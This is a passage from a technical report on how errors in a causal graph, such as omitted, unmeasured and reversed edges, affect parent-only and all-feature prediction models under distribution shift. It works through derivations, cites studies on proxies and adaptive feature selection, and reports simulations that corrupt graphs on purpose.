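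The damage grows quickly with the number of omitted parents. If three parents have correlations of 0.8 with one another and the graph keeps only one, its coefficient rises to 1.3. The two omissions add 0.26 to the error in the training domain, about as much as omitting one independent parent, but a shift in the kept parent now adds 0.64d², four times as much as before. *Causal Local States* describes a cluster of edges that are all real although only one of them matters for prediction. If the variables in such a cluster are near-copies of one another, one edge is enough for prediction only while the variables move together.

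### Parents nobody measured

Some causes are not in the data. A telephone health survey, for example, does not record genes. Li and colleagues' results do not require a causal graph, but they hold only if the data contain every direct cause of the outcome and nothing that the outcome affects. Their setting allows hidden variables that are not direct causes. Measuring every direct cause is a demanding requirement for most targets in medicine or social science.

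In the baseline model, an unmeasured parent's contribution becomes part of the noise in Y. With four such parents, the variance of that noise rises from 1 to 2, and so does the parent-only model's error. The all-feature model also loses the four parents, but the child still depends on them through Y, so least squares raises the weight on the child from ½ to ⅔.

| Four of the parents are | Parent-only error | All-feature error, training domain | Weight on the child | Break-even δ² |
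|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the data and the graph | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 |
| In the data, missing from the graph | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6 |
| Missing from the data | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 3 |

With m unmeasured parents, the models break even at δ² = 2 + 0.25m, so each unmeasured parent raises the break-even point a quarter as much as an omitted parent does. This difference is hard to see in training-domain accuracy, where the all-feature model leads by 1.50 when the graph omits the four parents and by 1.33 when they are unmeasured. But when they are unmeasured, more of that lead comes from the child, and the model's accuracy falls further when the child becomes noisy.

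### A proxy for an unmeasured parent

A feature can stand in for an unmeasured parent without being an effect of the target. A laboratory test may reflect an illness that nobody recorded, for instance, while the illness is what affects the outcome. Zuo and Wang analyse the simplest system of this kind:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + ε_Y

X = C₁ − C₂ + ε_X

C₁, C₂ and the two noise terms are independent standard normal variables. C₁ is unmeasured, so the parent-only model uses C₂ alone. X has no effect on Y, but X + C₂ equals C₁ + ε_X, a noisy measurement of the missing parent. A regression on both measured variables predicts C₂ + β(X + C₂), plus a constant if C₁ has a nonzero mean in training. The weight β is the variance of C₁ in the training data divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance of ε_X. If nothing perturbs the training data, both variances are 1 and β is ½.

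Zuo and Wang derive the parent-only model's error minus the error of the model that also uses X:

2β − β²(s_X² − s_C²) + β(2 − β)(μ − μ₀)².

Here s_X and s_C are the standard deviations of X and C₂ in the new domain, μ is the mean of C₁ there, and μ₀ is its mean in the training data. The proxy helps when the total is positive.

The term 2β is the benefit of tracking C₁, and the next term is the error that tracking adds. The difference s_X² − s_C² is the variance of the reading X + C₂, including both signal and noise, all of which enters the prediction with weight β. Noise added to C₂ raises s_X² and s_C² equally and cancels out of the difference, so a shift in the measured parent never changes which model is better. The last term covers a change in the average of C₁. The parent-only model misses the whole change, while the model with the proxy picks up a fraction β of it, which removes a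 fraction β(2 − β) of the resulting squared error.

With β = ½ and no shift, the reading has variance 2, and the formula gives an error difference of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, since the error is 2 without the proxy X and 1.5 with it. Adding noise of variance δ² to X lowers this difference by δ²/4, so dropping X reduces error only when the added variance exceeds 2. Shifting the mean of C₁ by μ raises the difference by 0.75μ², which moves the break-even point to δ² = 2 + 3μ². These thresholds are the same as for the child in the baseline model. In both systems, the all-feature model has a reading of something the parent-only model cannot predict, and that reading contains as much noise as signal.

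A graph error can therefore improve the parent-only model. Wrongly adding an arrow from X to Y brings the proxy X into the model and lowers its error from 2 to 1.5. *Causal Local States* notes that causal-discovery algorithms, which build graphs from data, are designed to filter out links that come from a hidden common cause, even though such links can improve prediction. When a parent is unmeasured, correcting the graph can make predictions worse, at least until a shift disrupts the proxy.

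In Zuo and Wang's simulation, a third of the 60 training environments, or domains, had a shift of up to 4 in the mean of C₁, a third had added noise in C₂, and a third had added noise in X. Across 60 test environments with the same mixture of shifts, the mean squared error was 3.38 for the parent-only model and 2.29 for the model with the proxy. This result depends on the mixture, because dropping the proxy never lowers the error under shifts in C₁ or C₂. For the 20 test environments with noise in X, the error formulas give a lower average error without the proxy (2.44) than with it (2.78).

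Under the training design, β ≈ 0.46 and the break-even noise variance is about 3.9 instead of 2. Part of the increase comes from the smaller weight on X, as with noisy training data in the baseline model. The rest arises because C₁ averages 0.67 in the training data, so an environment where it averages zero is a shift in C₁, which the proxy helps with.

### Whether hidden causes explain the all-feature model's success

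Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that all-feature models predict so well in new domains because hidden causes shift. In their setting, domains differ in the distribution of a hidden variable that affects both the features and the target. They prove that adding proxies, features that carry information about the hidden variable, makes the relation between features and target depend less on the domain. The proof assumes that the link between the hidden variable and its proxies stays intact, so it does not cover shifts that break the link. When the link is intact, Zuo and Wang's formula also favours the proxy.

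Reddy and colleagues have weaker evidence that real data fit this description. They find that the features, the target and the relation between them all differ across domains in eight tabular datasets, and take this as a sign of shifts in hidden causes. But a change in the target's own equation would produce the same differences. Some of the paper's estimates are also implausible. The targets are yes-or-no variables, which can share at most one bit of information with the domain. Yet for seven of the eight datasets, the paper estimates the dependence of the target on the domain, given the features, at about 2.

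Their comparison of three feature sets, taken from Nastl and Hardt, is more useful. The smallest set contains only clear causes, the next adds arguable causes, and the largest contains every feature. With XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, average accuracy in new domains was 69.9%, 76.7% and 77.0% respectively. With a neural network, it was 69.7%, 73.8% and 73.3%. Nearly all the improvement came from adding the arguable causes, and adding the remaining features slightly lowered the neural network's accuracy. This suggests that the smallest set predicts badly mainly because it contains too few features. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from true parents, since some of the arguable causes, such as obesity in the diabetes survey, may also be effects.

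### Choosing features from unlabelled data

If the value of a proxy depends on the shift, it would help to know which shift has occurred. Zuo and Wang's method, *environment-adaptive covariate selection*, tries to infer this from the features in the new domain, without any labels. It needs labelled data from many training domains and proceeds as follows:

1. Fit one model for each candidate set of features on the pooled training data.
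2. For each training domain, record the error of every model, along with a summary of the features such as their standard deviations and correlations.
3. Fit a selector, for example a small decision tree, that picks a model from the summary so as to minimise the average error.
4. In the new domain, compute the same summary from the unlabelled features and use the model that the selector picks.

No step requires a causal graph. The summaries work because different shifts change the features' distribution in different ways. In the example with C₁ and C₂, adding noise of variance 4 to X raises the variance of X from 3 to 7 and weakens its correlation with C₂ from −0.58 to −0.38. Adding the same noise to C₂ instead also raises the variance of X to 7, but it strengthens the correlation to −0.85. A selector that has both the variance and the correlation can tell the two cases apart, and the proxy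 is unreliable only in the first.

In the simulation, the selector's error was 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always keeping the proxy and 3.38 for always dropping it. The error formulas give about 2.09 for a perfect choice between those two models in every environment, so the selector made few mistakes that added much error. It did nearly as well when the training perturbations went only half as far as those in the test. When the standard deviation of C₂ was the only summary, its error was 2.36, worse than always keeping the proxy.

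The method can also fail without good training domains. With no perturbed training environments, the selector never learned to drop the proxy, so its error matched that of a model that always keeps the proxy. With five training environments per type of shift and very noisy training outcomes, the selector's error was 2.80, compared with 2.49 for always keeping the proxy.

A modeller who knows some of the parents can force them into every candidate set. In the simulations, this helped when outcomes were noisy and training data scarce. It can hurt if a supposed parent is not one, or if a true parent is correlated with an unmeasured one. In the second case, the measured parent's coefficient includes part of the unmeasured parent's effect, and the selector can no longer drop the measured parent when the correlation no longer holds.

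A harder limit comes from shifts that leave identical marks. Noise in C₁ and noise in X have exactly the same effect on the joint distribution of C₂ and X. If the added noise has variance 6 and β is ½, the two possibilities look like this:

| Where the noise is | Error without the proxy | Error with the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| In C₁ | 8 | 3 |
| In X | 2 | 3 |

Extra variation in C₁ also moves Y, so the proxy becomes more useful, whereas extra variation in X is pure noise. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two, and Zuo and Wang confirm in a separate simulation that their method cannot match the better model in both cases. Keeping the proxy is the better guess here unless the probability that the noise is in X exceeds 5/6, because wrongly dropping it incurs a loss of 5 and wrongly keeping it incurs a loss of 1. A few labelled cases would settle the question, as would knowing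 that a laboratory had changed its equipment.

### Results on bike rentals and census incomes

Zuo and Wang tested the method on two real datasets. The smaller contains 17,379 hourly records of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. Each day is a domain, and the task is to predict a transformed rental count from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. They divided 730 days into five consecutive blocks and tested on each block after training on the other four.

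The larger dataset, from the 2018 American Community Survey, has 51 domains, each a US state or territory. The task is to predict log income for about 1.66 million people from 590 columns. The method cannot try every set of features with so many columns, so it learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each column. Zuo and Wang's theoretical guarantee does not cover this version.

| Method | Bike rentals, mean squared error | Census income, mean squared error |
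|---|---|---|
| Least squares, all features | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Lasso | 35.09 | 0.6168 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 | Not run |
| Adaptive feature selection | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Contextual predictor | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

The lasso is a regression that shrinks small coefficients to zero. The contextual predictor uses the same kind of feature summary but lets every coefficient vary with that summary, not just the choice of features. On bike rentals, adaptive selection had 3.7% lower error than least squares, and the contextual predictor had 13% lower error. On incomes, both reduced the error by about half a percent or less, which is small compared with the variation between test blocks.

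Neither dataset provides a test of a parent-only model, because no method in the comparison started from a causal graph. The closest is invariant causal prediction, which searches for sets of features whose relation to the target is stable across domains and predicts from the features that all such sets share. For bike rentals, it found no stable set in any of the five rounds and predicted the same value for every hour. As the example with C₁ shows, this can happen when the mean of an unmeasured parent varies between domains, because then no set of measured features has a stable relation to the target. In that example, even the model that uses only C₂ has lower error in every environment than a model that uses no features.

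The contextual predictor's flexibility can increase its error. In the simulation, its error was 1.81, against 2.11 for adaptive selection. With eight irrelevant features added, its error was 3.02 against 2.15, because it had to estimate how each of their coefficients varied. In one version of the income test, both methods used a fixed summary of averages, spreads and category shares. Alaska's summary lay far outside the range of the training states, and the contextual predictor's error there was 24.11, against 0.89 for adaptive selection and 0.78 for least squares. At worst, adaptive selection shrinks coefficients it has already fitted to the pooled data.

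### Building a more stable proxy

Other methods fit a single model and do not adapt it to the new domain. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) extends anchor regression to cases where the shifting variable is unmeasured but the training data include a noisy proxy for it. One proxy is enough for a guarantee against shifts of limited size, but the guarantee covers fewer shifts than it would if the variable itself were measured. How many fewer depends on the amount of noise in the proxy, which cannot be determined from the data.

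Mazaheri, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Information Splitting*, consider an even less favourable setting, in which every cause and effect of the target is unmeasured and only proxies remain. A proxy for a hidden cause tends to make predictions more stable, while a proxy for a hidden effect that the shift also acts on makes them less stable. Many features mix the two. Mazaheri and colleagues try to extract the stable part of a mixed feature by training a model, separately for each value of the target, to predict a known stable proxy from that feature. Among cases with the same target value, the stable proxy is unrelated to the hidden effects, so the unstable part of the mixed feature does not help predict it. The models' outputs then replace the mixed feature. The theory assumes that the stable and unstable parts can be cleanly separated.

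Unlike Zuo and Wang's method, this one can work with a single training domain, but it requires knowing in advance which proxies are stable. In a test on census data, Mazaheri and colleagues predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, training on 2019 and testing on 2021. They treated education as the stable proxy, and commuting time and Medicaid enrolment as the mixed ones, because the pandemic had sent people home to work and kept people enrolled in Medicaid for longer.

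Averaged over nine states, accuracy in 2021 was 68.8% with all three features, 69.2% with education alone and 69.8% with education plus the engineered features. Using all three features unchanged still worked best in California, Florida, New York and North Carolina. This small set of features was chosen to make the effect of the shift easier to see, so the gain of one percentage point is probably more than the method would deliver on a full survey.

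## Wrong and reversed edges: effects of the target used as causes

A reversed edge that adds an effect of the target to the parent-only model usually raises the model's accuracy in the training domain, but how much it reduces accuracy in a new domain varies widely. In one extension of the baseline model, a single wrong edge makes the parent-only model worse than the all-feature model at every shift strength. In another, with shifts of the same size, the parent-only model still predicts better with two wrong edges. These results and the unsourced figures below were derived for this report.

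### What an effect adds to the model

In the baseline model, the child X, unlike the parents, contains information about the target's noise, ε, because ε affects the target Y and Y affects X. Adding X to a correct list of parents therefore reduces the training error from 1 to 0.5.

Each parent's coefficient also drops from 0.5 to 0.25, because the prediction becomes ½f + ½X, where f is the sum of the parents' contributions and X is the child. Half of the prediction now depends on the child's link to the target, which may not hold in a new domain.

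Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, simulated this with a lung cancer example. They trained random forests, boosted trees and neural networks on data from an imaginary observational study, using smoking and diet as predictors, with or without lung volume. Lung volume is a *collider*, a common effect of other variables, and including it biases the estimated effect of smoking. The models with lung volume predicted slightly better in a second observational study but worse in a simulated clinical trial that controlled lung volume and patients' finances. Because the comparison covers only one simulated trial, it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how strong a shift must be before leaving out the collider improves prediction.

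A simulation by Li and colleagues lets us check the algebra exactly. The target, Y, has three parents and noise of variance 1. Its child is 1 + 0.8Y + 2U plus noise of variance 1, where U is an unmeasured variable that equals 0 in one domain and 1 in the other. The child's mean therefore shifts by 2 between domains, while the target's mean stays the same.

By the reasoning of the baseline model, least squares gives the child a weight of 0.8/1.64 ≈ 0.49, and the training error is 1/1.64 ≈ 0.61. In the new domain the error rises by (0.49 × 2)² ≈ 0.95. The simulated errors for linear regression match closely:

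| Method | All features, same domain | All features, new domain | Parents only, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated from the formula | 0.61 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| Linear regression | 0.61 | 1.57 | 0.99 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 3.96 | 1.01 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.82 | 3.82 | 1.12 |
| Decision tree | 0.89 | 4.48 | 1.00 |

A linear model breaks even when the child shifts by about 1.28, so a shift of 2 is well past that point. The tree-based methods do much worse with the same child and shift. A likely reason is that the target's values cluster around 1, 11, 21 and 31, and the trees use the child partly to tell the clusters apart. When the child shifts, the trees then put some cases in the wrong cluster, with an error of about 10 each. The linear formulas may therefore underestimate the damage from a wrong edge when the model is a tree.

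### Additions that do little harm

Other wrong edges add a variable that is not an effect of the target, such as a cause of one of the target's parents. If the predictor also includes every true parent, the variable's correct coefficient is zero, and adding it hurts prediction only through the error in estimating that coefficient.

With n training cases and p independent, normally distributed features, least squares without an intercept has an expected error of σ²(n − 1)/(n − p − 1), where σ² is the variance of the target's noise. For the baseline model with five parents, adding ten irrelevant features raises the error by 0.125 with 100 training cases and by 0.010 with 1,000. Omitting one parent raises it by 0.25 at any sample size. The all-feature model includes the same ten features and incurs part of the same increase, so they change the difference in error between the two models by even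 less.

An irrelevant variable adds more error if it shifts a long way, because the shift multiplies whatever small coefficient the variable received by chance. If one such variable moves by ten of its standard deviations, including it adds about 1.09 to the expected error with 100 training cases, but only 0.10 with 1,000. A modeller with little data should therefore not assume that these edges are harmless.

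The zero coefficient also depends on the fitting method. Pichler and Hartig simulated two features with a correlation of 0.9, only one of which affected the target. With 1,000 cases, ordinary least squares and a neural network without regularisation (penalties or other measures against overfitting) gave the useless feature almost no effect. Random forests moved the most weight onto it, followed by the elastic net (a regression that penalises large coefficients) and boosted trees. A neural network with dropout, which switches off random units during training, also moved weight onto it.

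For example, suppose two such features each have variance 1, and the useful one has a coefficient of 1 while the other has a coefficient of 0. A ridge penalty of 0.1 changes these coefficients to about 0.73 and 0.23. This adds only 0.015 to the error in the training domain, because the two features move together there. If the useless feature moves by three standard deviations on its own, the error rises by another 0.46. A cause of a parent is often strongly correlated with that parent, so adding it to a regularised model is riskier than adding an unrelated variable.

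### Three effects under two kinds of shift

This version of the baseline model has three children of Y instead of one, each equal to Y plus its own independent noise of variance 1. The graph lists all the true parents but also wrongly lists j of the children as parents. If j is 3, the parent-only model is the same as the all-feature model.

Subtracting f from each admitted child leaves j readings of ε, each with its own noise. Least squares puts a weight of 1/(1 + j) on each reading, and the training error is 1/(1 + j). What happens next depends on how the children shift:

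- If each child gains independent noise of variance δ², the error rises by jδ²/(1 + j)². The squared weights add up.
- If all the children move by the same offset t, the prediction moves by jt/(1 + j), and the error rises by j²t²/(1 + j)². The weights add up first, and the square comes afterwards.

With δ² = 8 in one case and t² = 8 in the other, each child's shift adds the same amount to its own mean squared discrepancy from the target. The models' errors are nevertheless very different:

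| Children admitted | Weight on each | Training domain | Independent noise, δ² = 8 | Shared offset, t² = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct graph) | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 2.11 | 3.89 |
| 3 (all-feature model) | 1/4 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 4.75 |

Under independent noise, the all-feature model averages three separate disturbances, which partly cancel. A predictor based on a graph with one wrong edge relies on a single child, so that child's disturbance does not cancel. Its error exceeds the all-feature error by 0.25 + δ²/16, so it predicts worse at every shift strength. The correct graph predicts better than the all-feature model once δ² is above 4, but the tolerance to wrong edges remains zero however large the shift.

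When all the children shift by the same offset, averaging over them does not cancel it. Their total weight rises from ½ to ⅔ to ¾ as the model uses one, two and then three of them, and the same fraction of the offset enters the prediction. A graph that wrongly admits one or two children is therefore still better than a model that uses all three. At t² = 8, the correct graph's advantage over that model is 3.75. One wrong edge reduces it to 2.25, and two reduce it to 0.86.

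Wrong edges lower the break-even point here. The correct graph beats the all-feature model when t² is above 1.33, while a graph with one wrong edge does so above 0.8 and a graph with two does so above 0.71. Each effect wrongly used as a cause recovers some of the training-domain accuracy lost with the correct graph. For t² between 0.8 and 2, the graph with one wrong edge predicts better than both the correct graph and the all-feature model.

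Chen and Bühlmann (2020), in *Domain adaptation under structural causal models*, give an example of a shared shift. The target has noise of variance 0.2, and all the features have a mean of 1 in the training domain and −1 in the new one. Least squares puts a weight of 2/5 on each of two features. Its squared error in the training domain is 0.04, compared with 0.20 for the causal model. In the new domain, the causal model's error stays at 0.20, but the least-squares error rises to 2.60. As in the calculation above, a total weight of 0.8 on features that move by 2 shifts the prediction by 1.6, which adds 2.56 to the squared error.

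The example extends to a graph with one wrong edge. A model that uses only one of the two weighted features gives it a weight of ⅔ and has an error of 1.84 in the new domain, well above 0.20 but below 2.60. If the two features instead gained independent noise of variance 4, the model with one feature would still have an error of 1.84, while the model with both would have an error of 1.32. The models therefore rank in opposite orders under the two kinds of shift, as they do with three children.

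### When averaging protects the all-feature model

*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) argues for averaging in classification. Its setting has three classes and two sets of features. The *invariant* features always indicate the right class. The *spurious* features do so in training, but in the new domain each link breaks independently with probability p, and the feature then indicates a class at random.

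The first example is a model with two invariant and three spurious features. Its error rate in the new domain is p³/9, or about 8% at p = 0.9, because it fails only if all three spurious features indicate the same wrong class. Combining it with a second model that uses two different invariant features and three different spurious ones lowers the error rate to about 2.7%. The combined model fails only when at least five of the six spurious features agree on a wrong class.

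The improvement does not come from spurious features alone, since the combined model also has twice as many invariant ones. With n_v invariant and n_s spurious features, Lin and colleagues' general formula makes accuracy an increasing function of

(1 − p)√n_s + n_v/√n_s.

With n_v fixed, this expression falls until n_s reaches n_v/(1 − p), then rises. For five invariant features and p = 0.9, the minimum is at 50 spurious features. Adding a few spurious features therefore makes predictions worse, and adding many more brings a partial recovery. Even then, the spurious features are not worth including in this setting, because noise is so small that the invariant features alone give nearly perfect predictions.

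The three-child model has a similar low point, whose position depends on how informative the children are. If each child's own noise has variance τ², independent shifts in j children add an error of jδ²/(τ² + j)², which is largest when j equals τ². In the earlier calculation τ² was 1, so a single wrong edge was the worst case. With τ² = 4, each child predicts the target poorly and gets a small weight, and the added error keeps rising up to four children. A graph with one wrong edge then beats the all-feature model once δ² exceeds about 10.8, compared with 7 for the correct graph. The rule that a single wrong edge loses under independent noise therefore holds only for fairly precise children.

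Lin and colleagues also tested averaging on images of handwritten digits with 32 coloured patches. In training, every patch's colour matched the digit. In the test, each match could break with probability p. They trained two neural networks from different random starting points and combined their outputs. At p = 0.70, the networks were right 71% and 72% of the time and the combination 79%. At p = 0.90, the figures were 26%, 27% and 29%. When the images had only one spurious colour feature, combining the networks helped little, since both had learned the same feature. The experiment supports the claim that diverse unstable features are safer than a few. It did not include a model restricted to stable features, so it does not test how these networks compare with a predictor that uses a correct graph.

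### Between independent and shared shifts

Most real shifts probably fall between these two cases. In the diabetes survey, earlier treatment might lower blood pressure, cholesterol and stroke risk together, while a change in how clinics measure cholesterol would affect only that feature.

Let each of the three children gain noise of variance δ², with a correlation of ρ between the noise in any two of them. The error is then

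1/(1 + j) + [j + j(j − 1)ρ]·δ²/(1 + j)².

At a shift of δ² = 8, a causal-feature predictor whose graph has one wrong edge beats the all-feature model if the correlation ρ is above 0.25. With two wrong edges, ρ must be above about 0.30. A fairly weak correlation is therefore enough to raise the tolerance from zero wrong edges to two. As the shift grows, the threshold for one wrong edge falls towards 1/6.

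The signs of the offsets matter too. Suppose two children rise by t and the third falls by t, with t² = 8 as before. The offsets partly cancel in the all-feature model, so its error is 0.75, compared with 4.75 when all three children rose by t. An error of 0.75 is lower than the correct graph's. A modeller who knew the size of every feature's shift but not its sign could not tell which model would predict better.

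People who can see how a model works may push its features in a common direction. Kühne and colleagues study prediction as a game in which people respond to the published model. In their car insurance example, the insurer's formula uses the number of safety features and the colour of the car. A customer can lower the premium by changing either, but only the safety features change the risk of a claim. If several effects of the target are easy to manipulate, customers who want a low premium will move all of them in whichever direction lowers the prediction, which resembles the shared offset.

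A shift in the target favours the all-feature model here too. When Chen and Bühlmann change their example so that the target also shifts between domains, the causal model's error rises from 0.20 to 1.20, while the least-squares error rises only from 0.04 to 0.20. A model built on a graph that wrongly treated the features as causes would then predict better than one built on the correct graph.

### Which effect the graph admits

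If only some of the target's effects shift, it matters which of them the graph mistakes for causes. Suppose one of the three children gains noise of variance 16 and the other two stay as they were. The errors in the new domain are:

| Children in the model | Error |
|---|---|
| None (correct graph) | 1.00 |
| One stable child | 0.50 |
| Both stable children | 0.33 |
| The shifted child | 4.50 |
| The shifted child and one stable child | 2.11 |
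| All three (all-feature model) | 1.25 |

Reversing the edge to a stable child lowers the error by 0.5, while reversing the edge to the shifted child raises it by 3.5, although each adds 1 to the structural Hamming distance. The best set in the table is the "stable blanket" of Kühne and colleagues, which here consists of the parents and the two stable children. They prove that, for any given intervention, a predictor can do better than the stable blanket only if it uses a child that the intervention acts on or a descendant of such a child. Using the shifted child can still improve prediction when the shift is weak. In this example, the all-feature model predicts better than the stable blanket if the added variance is below 1.33.

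A second wrong edge can also undo the damage from the first. In the case of a single child, half of the child's noise variance might come from a measured variable M, as the market affects the price of a wine. If M shifts by an offset whose square is 8, a model with the parents and the child has an error of 2.5. Adding M as another false parent lets the model subtract M's contribution from the child, which lowers the error to 0.33 however far M shifts.

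Li and colleagues accept that a model that uses the target's parents, its children and the children's other parents is both accurate and robust if all of these are in the data. They advise against using the children because some of their other parents are usually unmeasured. The remedy also requires training data in which the market, M, varies, because data from a single market can't be used to estimate how much the market adds to the price.

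Chen and Bühlmann show that even a variable with no weight in least squares can help in this way. In their first shared-shift example, this variable is a third feature that shifts with the other two. Domain invariant projection uses unlabelled data from the new domain to find weights that give the same average prediction in both domains. It subtracts the third feature from the other two, which cancels the shift, and its error is 0.086 in both domains, less than half the causal model's. When the target shifts as well, the error rises to 4.07, because the method holds the average prediction constant when it should change with the target's average.

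### Missing and wrong edges together

A graph with several errors is likely to have more than one type. In the baseline model with one child, a model that omits m parents has unexplained variance of v = 1 + 0.25m in the target. If the graph also admits the child, least squares gives it a weight of v/(v + 1), which grows with every omitted parent. At δ² = 8, where the all-feature error is 2.5, the errors are:

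| Parents omitted | Error without the child | Weight on the child if admitted | Error with the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 3.02 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 3.48 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 4.22 |

Omitting four parents adds 1 to the error of a correct graph, and including the child adds 1.5. A graph with both mistakes has an error of 4.22, more than the 3.5 it would have if the two increases simply added up. This is because the model uses the child to estimate the contribution of the missing parents as well as ε, so it gives the child more weight, and the child's added noise increases the error more.

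The same combination of graph errors improves accuracy in the training domain. Omitting four parents raises the error from 1 to 2, but including the child as well lowers it to 0.67. A modeller who judged graphs by their accuracy on held-out data from that domain would therefore prefer the graph with five errors to the correct one. When the four parents are missing, including the child still lowers the error under weak shifts, up to δ² = 3, the same break-even point as for four unmeasured parents.

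The wrong edge can also reduce error under a strong shift that affects the omitted parents. Suppose each of the four omitted parents rises by 1, which raises the target by 2, while the child again gains noise of variance 8. Without the child, the model misses that rise and its error is 6. With the child, it picks up two-thirds of the rise and its error is 4.67. Both errors are higher than the all-feature model's 2.5.

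Using an effect of the target as a cause can make the parent-only model worse than the all-feature model only if it also lacks some parents. With one child and no parents omitted, the wrong edge makes the two models identical. Omitting one parent as well puts the parent-only model behind by 0.52, although omitting four parents without the wrong edge would have left it ahead by 0.50. With three children and a shared offset, it would have stayed ahead with two wrong edges. A tolerance given as a number of edge errors therefore also has to specify the type of each error and the direction in which the features shift.

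## Simulations that corrupt the graph on purpose

No published experiment appears to have measured this tolerance directly, by varying the number of wrong edges and comparing parent-only and all-feature models under shift. Several experiments corrupt a known graph and measure how much worse another method then performs. In most of them, missing and reversed edges do more harm than added ones. But they mostly measure the accuracy of causal-effect estimates or of explanations of a model's output, and only some of their findings apply to prediction in a new domain.

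### Choosing among trained networks

Kyono and van der Schaar (2019), in *Improving Model Robustness Using Causal Knowledge*, come closest. They use a causal graph to choose among neural networks, not among features. They train 100 networks with the same architecture on all the features. For each network, they replace the target in a separate dataset with the network's predictions and calculate how well the graph fits the modified data. They then rank the networks by a combination of this fit and ordinary prediction error, and keep the top ten.

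The true graphs in their simulations had between 4 and 64 variables. In the new domain, the noise in at least one randomly chosen variable had a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, instead of 0 and 1. In one test, they removed a growing share of the graph's edges at random. Even an incomplete graph helped them choose better networks for the new domain than prediction error alone. The two methods are the same when no edges are left. In another test, on 100 random graphs, they added or reversed edges into the target. The further the damaged graph was from the true one in Hamming distance, the worse the chosen networks predicted in the new domain.

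These tests link graph errors to prediction error under shift, but they do not show how much graph error a parent-only model can tolerate. Every network in the tests uses every feature, so even an empty graph leaves a working predictor, whereas a parent-only model with no parents predicts the same value for everyone. Missing edges should therefore harm a parent-only model more. The second test also mixes invented edges, which may be nearly harmless, with reversed ones, and Kyono and van der Schaar plot the result only against the total distance.

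### False edges compared with hidden ones

Someone who is unsure about an edge can guess or leave it open. *Use What You Know* (Reuter, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) compares these options for a *causal foundation model*, a neural network that trains on many simulated datasets (here 1.6 million) and then predicts the effects of interventions in new ones. The network takes the data and a table with an entry for each ordered pair of variables. An entry of 1 means the first variable directly or indirectly causes the second, −1 means it does not, and 0 means the relationship is unknown.

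The simulated graphs had 2 to 52 variables. On 100,000 samples, Reuter and colleagues either hid a fraction of the entries in the graph input by setting them to 0 or falsified the same fraction by flipping their signs. Accuracy fell quickly with false entries and gradually with hidden ones, but they report the size of the drop only in a plot. In a separate test on 30,000 datasets, the network's mean squared error with every entry hidden was statistically indistinguishable from that of a network with no graph input.

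Some of the damage from false entries may come from the design of the test. The network trained only on tables with correct and hidden entries, so it could not learn that an entry might be false. Flipping entries one at a time can also produce an impossible table in which two variables cause each other.

A two-variable example from the same paper shows that giving the network the wrong causal direction can produce a larger error than giving it none. The outcome is Y = 0.25T plus normal noise, and the data alone cannot show whether T causes Y or the reverse. Suppose T does cause Y, so that setting T to a value t makes the true average of Y 0.25t. Without information about the direction, the network gives both possibilities equal weight and predicts an average of 0.125t. With the wrong direction, it predicts that T has no effect and the average is 0, which makes the squared error of the average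 four times as large as with no information. Stating a direction therefore lowers the expected squared error in this example only if the chance of being right is above 75%.

A parent-only model either includes a feature or leaves it out, so it can't represent uncertainty about whether the feature is a parent. But a modeller can fit one model with the disputed feature and one without, then average their predictions. In the baseline model, doing this with the child gives the compromise with a weight of ¼, which predicts better than either model alone across a wide range of shifts.

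### Removing, reversing and adding edges in a gene network

*Causal Integrated Gradients* provides the most detailed numbers. The method measures how much each input contributes to a neural network's output, and it uses a causal graph to pass some of the credit from a feature back to that feature's causes. One test uses simulated data on more than 2,000 genes. A few "backbone" genes drive the development of the simulated cells, while "housekeeping" genes play no part in it. The score measures how highly the method ranks the driving genes, with 0 for a random ranking and 100 for a perfect one. With the correct graph, the average score over five runs is 97.8. Corrupting the edges among the backbone genes lowers it as follows:

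| Share of edges corrupted | Removed | Reversed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 93.3 | 78.6 | 96.4 |
| 50% | 89.5 | 61.8 | 95.4 |
| 75% | 70.4 | 50.7 | 93.9 |

Reversing a quarter of the edges lowers the score by 19 points, more than twice the drop from removing half of them. The same corruptions among the housekeeping genes leave the score between 96.4 and 98.0. A second test, on simulated systems with 100 to 1,000 features, compares the method's ranking of features with their true causal effects. Again, only removing or reversing edges does much harm.

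The neural network in these tests uses every gene and makes the same predictions whatever the graph, so the scores don't measure accuracy in a new domain. The paper suggests that the added edges did no harm because they reflect no real dependency, so their fitted weights shrink towards zero. The same happens to an irrelevant variable in a parent-only model that has all the true parents. The tests were designed to add only edges that could not create a loop, which excludes the most dangerous wrong edges, those from an effect of the target back to the target.

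The large difference between reversing and removing an edge does not carry over to a model that uses only the target's parents, because either error on a parent's edge removes that parent from the model. Reversing the edge to a child adds the child to the model as a false parent, but this harms prediction only after a shift, and these tests do not include one.

Smaller experiments rank the error types similarly, though again for outcomes other than prediction in new domains. *Active Learning for Optimal Intervention Design in Causal Models* (2022) searches for the best intervention in simulated systems, including one with a ten-variable graph in which every pair of variables is connected. It finds that performance falls as more edges are missing or reversed, while extra edges have a relatively mild effect. *Neural Bayesian Network Understudy* (2022) makes ten faulty versions of a small textbook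 network by removing or adding one edge at a time. Removing an edge makes the estimated probabilities vary more from sample to sample, while adding one seems to do no harm.

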